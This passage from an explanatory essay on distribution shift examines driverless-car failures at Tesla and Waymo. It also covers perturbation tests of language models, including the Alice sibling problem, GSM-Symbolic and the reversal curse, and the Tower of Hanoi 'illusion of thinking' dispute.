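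More varied data would probably help here too. In Zech and colleagues' study, networks trained on a single source had AUCs of 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, and the network trained on both sources had 0.815, although there were so few cases that the difference could be due to chance. But combining data from hospitals with very different rates of disease also creates the shortcut that made those networks look better than they were. Testing on patients from the same hospitals cannot reveal this, so Zech and colleagues recommend testing such systems on X-rays from a wide range of other hospitals before doctors rely on them.

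## Driverless cars and rare events

In his 2024 essay on outliers, Marcus explained distribution shift using a fatal crash in which a Tesla hit an overturned lorry. He quoted Phil Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, who said the system had no training on pictures of an overturned double trailer and "just didn't know what it was." The lorry was a familiar object in an unusual pose, like the rotated objects that the older vision networks failed to recognise in Ollikka and colleagues' experiment.

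### What happened in Fontana

The quotation comes from a Wall Street Journal video about Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to watch the road. According to VoiceTube's transcript of the video, the crash happened in Fontana, California, on May 5, 2021. ABC7's *Fatal Tesla crash on 210 Freeway near Fontana prompts investigation* (2021) cites the California Highway Patrol as saying that the lorry had overturned five minutes earlier and a passing motorist had stopped to help. The collision killed the Tesla's driver and badly injured the motorist and the lorry driver.

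The Highway Patrol said on May 13 that Autopilot was on but retracted that a day later, according to InsideEVs' *CHP Said Autopilot Was Engaged In Fatal Tesla Crash, Denied It Later*. The Journal, which obtained video and partial data from the car, later reported that Autopilot had been driving. Tesla says the car warned the driver 19 times to keep his hands on the wheel and started braking before the impact.

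Koopman's explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from incomplete data. If Tesla is right about the braking, some part of the software did detect an obstacle, though too late. Faulty sensing is another possible cause. In a similar crash near Los Angeles that year, the Journal found that one of the car's cameras detected a crashed pickup truck and another did not. Tesla relied mainly on cameras, while many competitors add lidar, which measures the distance to an object with laser pulses whether or not the software can identify it. Marcus wrote that a car needs a general rule such as "don't run into big things", and lidar makes that rule easier to apply.

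The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), focused more on the human drivers. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 956 crashes that allegedly involved Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 cases, and in 59 of these an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react. They concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. But a driver's inattention only matters if the software also fails, and NHTSA noted that these crashes were often severe because neither the driver nor the system reacted properly. The analysis does not mention Fontana by name.

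An earlier crash of this kind happened in Taiwan in June 2020, when a Tesla hit an overturned lorry. The driver said Autopilot was on, according to Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck*. Tesla could have added such scenes to its training data, but a car may encounter a great many other strange things on a road.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event, and a car encounters each kind once every 10 million miles on average. It would then encounter some strange event every 1,000 miles on average (10,000,000 / 10,000), which is about a month's driving for many Americans.

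A company with a large fleet can look for these events and fix the software after each failure. Whether this works depends on how many kinds of event there are. The table compares the example above with one in which there are a thousand times as many kinds, each a thousand times rarer. In both cases, the fleet drives 100 million miles, and engineers then fix the software to handle every kind of event the fleet encountered.

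| | 10,000 kinds, each once in 10 million miles | 10 million kinds, each once in 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Strange events before the fixes | One per 1,000 miles | One per 1,000 miles |
| Events the fleet meets | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of kinds it meets at least once | Over 99.9% | About 1% |
| Unfixed events after the fixes | One per 22 million miles | One per 1,010 miles |

In the second case, 100 million miles of experience has achieved almost nothing. Statisticians call a distribution like this heavy-tailed. According to *Heavy tail ceiling problem for AV* (2018), a summary of a paper by Koopman, such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving and fixing each failure as it occurs. Koopman wanted cars to detect when they had met something unexpected, so that they could stay safe without understanding it. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of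 rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that researchers often invoked this "long-tail challenge" but had never rigorously defined it.

A rare event need not be out-of-distribution. If a company trains and deploys its cars on the same roads, an overturned lorry has some chance of appearing in the training data, so it is within the support of the training distribution even if it never appeared. Whether an event was impossible in training or merely absent makes little difference to how the network handles it, but it matters a great deal to the company, because its cars will eventually encounter the absent event if they drive enough.

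### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates driverless taxis. In every US state, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing close to children getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week, so similar incidents had probably happened before.

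School buses are common, and the cars had detected them. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated August 20. Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

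This could be described as a distribution shift inside the system, since the feature that moves the car out of the way now received different predictions about the same streets. It does not fit Koopman's description of a car that meets an object it has never seen. Waymo's fix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing the road. The company installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17.

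The violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, 2025). Five happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place, though some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, saying its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

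NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, describes a later violation with a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. The car had done roughly what Koopman recommended, which was to detect its own uncertainty and wait, but a rule to stop for school buses still depends on a machine or a person correctly judging whether it applies.

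The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by March 2026 the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets, and that no car had hit a child while passing a bus. In November, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo says it has received no tickets since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

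Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Five other vehicles illegally passed the same bus as the Waymo car on January 12. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 25 are a tiny share of that, but its cars are also a tiny share of the traffic, so we can't tell from these numbers which kind of driver is worse.

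### Crash rates

The comparison is better for crashes. Waymo compares its crash rate per mile driven with no one at the wheel to an estimate for human drivers. It claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the crash rate per million miles is falling, although the number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as Waymo added cars.

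The strength of this evidence depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles. Over 96 million miles, an equally safe fleet would have about 288, give or take about 17 by chance. A fleet with an 82% lower rate would have about 52, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Deaths are much rarer. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025), which discusses a Waymo dataset of that size, puts the human rate at roughly one death per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would still have a 38% chance of driving 96 million miles without a death (e^−0.96 ≈ 0.38). That chance would fall to 5% at about 300 million miles.

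These calculations assume that the cars and the roads stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) objects that every software update and every change in operating conditions may invalidate earlier experience. The school-bus fault, for example, arrived in an update a month after the fleet had passed 100 million miles. He adds that the human crash rate is hard to determine because it varies with so many factors. Crash rates also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody, such as passing a school bus.

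Even so, only a large error could account for the whole 82% reduction. It is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers would, on the roads and in the conditions where Waymo operates.

### How operators limit exposure

Waymo carefully chooses those roads and conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. In California, the company needs a permit to enlarge this domain. The state approved an extension to San Diego, Sacramento and other areas in November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Limiting the domain changes P_test, the distribution of inputs in use, to suit the model, whereas most remedies for distribution shift change the model.

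Waymo used this remedy after an empty car drove into deep water on April 20, 2026. The car detected the flood but slowed down instead of stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day with weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. It had not yet developed a permanent fix. The limits were not enough, or not in the right places. In May, Waymo had to suspend service in Georgia and Texas when cars kept entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

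Simulation makes rare events common. Engineers can make a lorry overturn in one simulated mile out of a thousand, see how often the car crashes, and scale that rate down to match how often lorries overturn on real roads. This is the importance weighting described earlier, so it cannot help with events nobody thought to simulate.

Remote workers and software updates handle the remaining cases. An update can correct a fault in thousands of cars within days, whereas human drivers learn one at a time. But cars with the same software also make the same mistakes. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The month before, six others had driven past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the zones, gave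 too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in late June.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered another closed construction zone, near Burlingame. Six days later, California banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips in its other markets too. This incident is the best evidence of distribution shift in Waymo's record. Construction zones are common, but their layouts differ, and a fix based on at least 13 earlier incidents did not prevent it.

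### Cars that reason

A driving system might handle an unfamiliar scene better if it could reason before acting, as a reasoning model does before answering. For example, if it saw lights in unusual positions on a dark freeway, it might work out that something large was lying across the road, even if it had never seen an overturned truck.

But reasoning takes time, which drivers often lack. A car at 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres per second, so it would cover 145 metres while a model reasoned for five seconds. The car can slow down first, but only if a faster system has already detected that the scene is unusual. And reasoning would not have prevented the mistake of January 12 if the model had made the same error as the remote worker and classified the bus's signals as off.

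### Whether safe driving answers Marcus

In 2024 Marcus said driverless cars struggle because machine learning is bad at outliers. Waymo now carries passengers in 15 metropolitan areas, and its published injury rates are far below those of human drivers. Most crashes happen in ordinary situations, to people who are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. So a system can be weak on unfamiliar inputs and still do a difficult job more safely than people, if it handles ordinary situations very well and usually stops or asks for help in the others.

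But Marcus's larger claim is about general intelligence, and Waymo's safety record is weak evidence about that because it depends heavily on keeping unfamiliar situations away from the cars. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix can rent a car in Naples, drive nervously for a day or two, and manage. Waymo, by contrast, needs maps, permits and remote workers in place before its cars start driving in a new city.

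## School word problems with small changes

Researchers can make small changes to text themselves, which they can't do with traffic. They take questions that a model answers correctly, change the names, the numbers or an irrelevant detail, and ask again. Someone who can work out the price of four apples can also work out the price of seven pears, so the model's score should stay the same. If it falls, the model's earlier success probably depended on something in the original wording.

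These perturbation tests do not require access to the training data. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sorts changes that preserve a question's meaning into six families, including misspellings, padding and irrelevant sentences, and makes each change gradually more severe. A fair test needs a new version that is as hard and as clear as the old one, and enough questions to distinguish a real drop from chance. Many tests do not meet this standard, and according to *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026), most mix the change in wording with other difficulties, such as ambiguity, distractors or the need for specialist knowledge.

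### The Alice problem

Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does each of her brothers have? The answer is seven, because Alice is a sister too. In general, if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, each brother has M + 1 sisters, and N makes no difference.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave this problem to dozens of language models. They had made it public in May 2024, and an early version of their paper, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), already reported that leading models broke down on it. They used four versions:

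| Version | Alice's siblings, in the order given | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers, 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters, 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters, 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers, 1 sister | 2 |

The team asked each version at least 30 times with each of several prompts, some of which told the model to think carefully and check its work. GPT-4o did best, answering 59% correctly, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 51% and GPT-4 with 48%. Most other models scored well below 40%, and some, such as Cohere's Command R+, never answered correctly.

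The averages don't show how much results varied between versions. GPT-4 was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. Its usual mistake was to answer M, leaving Alice out. On version 3, even GPT-4o gave the wrong number more often than the right one, so taking the most common of many answers would not have helped.

The models did much better on three easier questions about the same family: how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original problem, M + 1. So the models could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl, but they often failed when asked how many sisters her brother has.

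Nezhurina and colleagues describe the four versions as differing only in their numbers, but the table shows that they also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters come first. We therefore can't tell from the experiment which change caused the swings. Neither change should matter to someone who understands the question.

The wrong answers also sounded convincing. When the team asked models how sure they were, most expressed high confidence in their wrong answers, and they often kept those answers when a user objected. Some made up explanations, such as Command R+, which gave a wrong number while speculating that some of the siblings might identify as non-binary.

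### Reasoning models and harder versions

The original problem assumes that all the siblings have the same parents. To remove this ambiguity, the team wrote a version about friends. In it, Alice has three male and six female friends, everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else, and nobody has any other friends. The question is how many female friends one of the male friends has, and the answer is again seven.

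They gave this version to reasoning models, whose training data might already have contained the original. The table compares the results with two tests of competition mathematics:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 97% | 59% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 90% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 73% | 94% | 0.3% |

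The team also used two harder problems, one about cousins and one about colleagues. Averaged over all three, the largest ordinary language models scored well below 20%, most mid-sized reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%, and OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%. This clear improvement did not always require reinforcement learning. The model s1.1-32B was made by training an ordinary model to imitate about 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and it beat DeepSeek-R1 on the friends problem.

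But the reasoning models' scores still fluctuated. In the colleague problem, Alice and Bob each belong to a circle of colleagues, and a woman called Matilda belongs to both. Only one number changes between versions, so this is a cleaner test than the original. o3-mini was right over 90% of the time when Alice had one female colleague and under 10% of the time when she had six. o1-preview had solved the cousin problem almost perfectly, but its score on this one ranged from under 60% to over 80%.

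Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults, and arguably children, can easily solve the simple problem, but they give no human scores. They are probably right about that problem, but the colleague problem is harder, and many people might get it wrong at the first attempt. Human scores matter less for the fluctuations, since there is no obvious reason why people would solve the version with one female colleague and fail the version with six. A bigger limitation, which the team acknowledges, is that the problems are not very diverse, and almost all of them have the answer M + 1.

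### How contamination can produce both results

Contamination of the training data is one possible explanation for why a model can solve 94% of a set of competition problems but almost none of the problems about Alice's friends.

The team demonstrated this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that rarely solved the Alice problem. After further training on examples of the problem, it solved most versions almost every time, and it also did well when Bob replaced Alice. The team then tried a version in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The model did badly again. Anyone who had tested it only on the original problem would have concluded that it could reason about families. Developers can make the same mistake with a benchmark that has been on the internet for years.

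Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar pattern of scores, nearly perfect on the original problem and poor on the version with Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into its training data. The experiment with Llama shows that a leak could cause this pattern, but not that one occurred. Anthropic released the model only about a month after the problem became public, which left little time for a leak.

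The reasoning models' results could also have an explanation other than contamination. Developers train these models heavily on competition mathematics, so a model could have learned to solve such problems properly and still be bad at puzzles about who is friends with whom.

### Learning "A is B" but not "B is A"

A related test changes only the order in which a fact is stated. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team paired invented celebrities at random with invented descriptions and trained models further on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." When they then gave a model the description, it was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

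The failure occurs when a model learns a fact in only one order during training and has to recall it in the other. If the sentence about Daphne Barrington is in the prompt instead, a chatbot can easily say who directed the film.

The cause resembles that of Marcus's 1998 result. A model trained to predict the next word of the sentence learns to produce the description after the name, but not the name after the description, just as his network, trained on even numbers, did not learn to copy a final 1.

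If this is right, a different training objective should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which has a different training objective. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0% and GLM about 80%. A new way of training Llama on the facts raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. When they trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, the models became far better at reversal tasks. Marcus was right that more data alone would not fix this kind of failure, but the remedy did not require explicit variables.

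### Apple's GSM-Symbolic

The best-known perturbation test came from researchers at Apple. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, started from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 school word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and a version with one statement that looks relevant but isn't. In all, they tested 25 models. Five of them scored as follows:

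| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | One irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

New numbers usually lowered accuracy more than new names, and the irrelevant statements lowered it by far the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Several models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement.

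Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. For the small models, all three kinds of change seemed to support this. For GPT-4o and the two o1 models, the evidence came mostly from the irrelevant statements, because new names and numbers reduced their accuracy little or not at all.

### Drops within sampling error

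Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* that many of the drops could be due to chance. A score on 100 questions is imprecise. If a model's true accuracy is 88%, the standard error of its score is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percentage points, so the score could easily be 6 points too high or too low. The small model Phi-3.5-mini had fallen from 88% to 82.1%, which is within that range. The critics found no significant difference between the original problems and those with new names and numbers for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new problems and one did better. When they considered a group of models together, they did find weak evidence of a general decline.

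The new problems were also slightly harder. One original problem was about 62 toys, but its template used totals between 100 and 500. The critics estimated that on this template, the larger numbers alone would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting every sum right from 86.6% to 82.1%.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that someone who really understands a school problem will solve nearly every version of it, so any noticeable variation is a sign of poor reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues had already answered that people also forget to carry a digit or miscopy a number, and that such slips are weak evidence about whether they understood the problem, though neither side tested people.

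The critics' own test was also flawed, because it treated the two sets of problems as unrelated. Each new problem came from an original one, and ignoring this makes real differences harder to detect. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, avoided this by letting each template have its own difficulty. They reran 20 of the open models and found a significant difference for only eight. They also confirmed that the new problems contained larger numbers on average, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the difference stopped being significant when they changed the style of the worked examples in the prompt. So the effect of new names and numbers was real for some small models, but much less general than the 2024 paper had suggested.

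### Irrelevant or ambiguous?

The effect of the irrelevant statements was significant for every model, so chance cannot explain it. But the statements may not have been truly irrelevant. People usually mention things for a reason, so a reader might think that the small kiwis shouldn't count.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not published its problems containing irrelevant statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and the models' scores fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then checked every added statement and judged only 117 irrelevant. On those 117 problems, all three models scored within 2 points of their usual accuracy, and the differences were not significant.

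That result includes GPT-4o, which had fallen by about 32 points in Apple's test, so ambiguity plausibly explains much of the original drop. But the check was very strict, and a language model did it. It rejected a statement that an item had been on sale for €12 "last month", which most people would ignore when working out today's bill. If language models tend to treat details as relevant when people wouldn't, using one as the checker will remove the problems that expose this tendency. This worry is smaller because the drops were still not significant when a second model did the checking and kept 36% of the statements instead of 12%, but a panel of people would have been a better judge.

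Some newer tests try to avoid the problem. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses fixed rules to alter only the text of a question, so that no new statement can create an ambiguity. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new variants that keep the original answer, so researchers can replace the questions each time they run the test, which makes contamination less likely.

### What remains in the models of 2026

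Changing the names and numbers in a problem now makes little difference even to fairly small commercial models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. Its accuracy was 1.3 percentage points lower than on the original problems, and of the problems it could solve in one form, it failed 1.8% in the other. Letting the model write and run Python code did not make it more robust, so arithmetic errors were probably not the main cause.

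A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its answers change, for example if 5% go from right to wrong and another 5% go from wrong to right. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text changes individual answers in this way while overall accuracy barely moves. Stable accuracy is therefore little assurance to a user who asks a question only once.

Larger failures occur when a question looks like a familiar type but isn't one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares riddles that contain a trick with similar questions whose obvious answer is right. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96.8% of the real riddles right but only 48.3% of the questions without a trick. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reasoned as if there were a trick in about 78% and 68% of those cases, although both estimates are uncertain by roughly 20 points. Models seem to use the form of a riddle as a shortcut,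 since most questions in their training text that sound like riddles are riddles.

Gemini 3.1 Pro has mostly overcome this. It scored 97.8% on the riddles and 91.1% on the questions without a trick, where it looked for a trick only 3.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already a reasoning model, so the improvement probably came from better training, not just from adding a chain of thought.

Other evidence suggests that extra reasoning time helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *BrainBench* (2026) sorts trick questions into categories and tests some models with and without extended thinking. On questions that invite a false assumption, Claude Opus with extended thinking had the best score, 87%. But on questions involving negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with extended thinking had the worst score, 47%, while the much weaker GPT-4o Mini got 73%. These scores are all multiples of one fifteenth,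 so each may be based on very few answers, and GPT-5.4 could have scored below GPT-4o Mini by chance. Two categories tied for the lowest average, 40%. In one of them, the answer depends on a physical constraint that the question doesn't state, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 73%.

Models also do not always use all the time available for reasoning. *The Illusion of Robustness* cites a 2026 finding that long irrelevant passages can make a model's chain of thought shorter and its answers worse. None of these tests covers the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and the difference between the two Gemini models shows how quickly such results go out of date.

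## Tower of Hanoi and the "illusion of thinking" dispute

Perturbation tests change a problem's wording but leave the length of its solution about the same. Researchers can also make the solution longer while keeping the problem the same, and Tower of Hanoi suits this purpose well. The puzzle has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

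Before the largest disc can move, the player has to move the other n − 1 discs to the middle peg. Afterwards, the player has to move them again, on top of the largest. The smallest possible number of moves, M(n), is therefore

M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1

One disc takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n discs take 2^n − 1. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves without making any single move harder. The player only needs to alternate between moving the smallest disc to the next peg, always going round in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc.

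### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple, including several of the researchers behind GSM-Symbolic, published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which became far better known than most papers in the field. *The Illusion of Thinking* studied reasoning models using Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that can be made any size. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

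The team chose puzzles partly because they suspected that the models' training data included problems from the usual mathematics tests. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and any illegal move made the attempt a failure.

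The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles, and wrote much less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored zero on large ones. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves.

The models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which they began to fail. Then the chains became shorter, although the models had plenty of tokens left. This was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Even when the researchers put an algorithm for solving the puzzle in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before.

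In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the study the latest in a long line of demonstrations, starting with his own in 1998, that neural networks struggle with distribution shift. He had already described it as "a knockout blow for LLMs". The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati had been testing language models' ability to plan for years, and Shojaee and colleagues cite two of his papers. The first, written with Karthik Valmeekam and others in 2022, reported that language models still could not plan. In the second, from 2024, OpenAI's o1 did significantly better than earlier models.

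### The rebuttal that began as a joke

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen of the funding organisation Open Philanthropy had the idea and ran the experiments. The AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing, and the first version named it as lead author. The trade site RCR Wireless wrongly credited the paper to Claude's developer, Anthropic, according to the correction in its article *Anthropic fires back*.

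The Decoder reported that Lawsen then said he had meant the paper as a joke and that it was full of errors. In a passage Kellogg quotes in *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Lawsen says that he intended obvious satire, but that a researcher told him conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. The errors included a formula that counted ten tokens per move where the text said five, and the assumption that models write out the full list of moves again at every step.

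Marcus dismissed the paper because of its origin and its errors. Although the paper was a joke, its objections may still be valid, and each of the three main ones deserves an answer.

Lawsen argued that models stopped because the full answers were too long for their output limit. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 discs (4,095 moves, about 41,000 tokens) but not for 13. Eight discs need only about 2,600 tokens for the final list of moves. In a corrected version, Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well before the limit, and suggested instead that they chose to stop early, as some of them stated in their answers. Stopping early may explain some incomplete answers, but not illegal moves near the beginning. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50.

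*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested this objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request continuing from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more discs, so output length was at most part of the problem.

**Impossible puzzles.** Lawsen correctly pointed out that the original study's River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their results to puzzles with at most five pairs. They point out that the models they tested mostly failed with three or more pairs, although the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings.

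Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini only solvable versions. It succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzles are long but easy, because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, without anyone leaving their own agent. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs (2 × 100 − 3), so Gemini could produce almost 200 correct moves in a row when the pattern was simple enough.

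Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials to give a reliable figure. The program appears in many textbooks, so the models may have remembered it. For that reason, Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models use tools. They compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher knows the answers and wants to find out what the student understands.

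That is reasonable in a study of what a model can do by itself. But AI companies sell whole systems, and a chatbot with a code interpreter can easily solve a ten-disc puzzle. The researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asked why a discussion of AGI should consider only the language model when chatbots already come with a code interpreter.

### How small errors add up

If each move is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, the chance of a perfect solution is

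p^(2^n − 1)

For ten discs and an accuracy of 99.9% per move, this is 0.999^1,023, or about 36%.

| Accuracy per move | 5 discs (31 moves) | 8 discs (255 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) | 12 discs (4,095 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | Practically 0% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 66% |

An extra disc doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves 90% of puzzles of one size will solve about 81% with one more disc, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% with each further disc.

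Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, expected models that really follow an algorithm to get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and models that match patterns to fail abruptly. But the formula above, which they also give, predicts an abrupt failure even for a model that has learned the algorithm perfectly and occasionally makes a mistake. We therefore can't distinguish the two kinds of model from a sudden collapse alone.

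DeepSeek-R1's results on Tower of Hanoi look like those of a model with a constant error rate per move. It solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At that rate, it should solve about 3% of the puzzles with nine discs, and its accuracy did collapse at nine.

Shojaee and colleagues argue against a similar explanation, that the models fail because they pick each token partly at random. They made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, and it failed slightly earlier, at eight discs. This makes random choice an unlikely cause, but a model can still make mistakes without it, and those add up in the same way.

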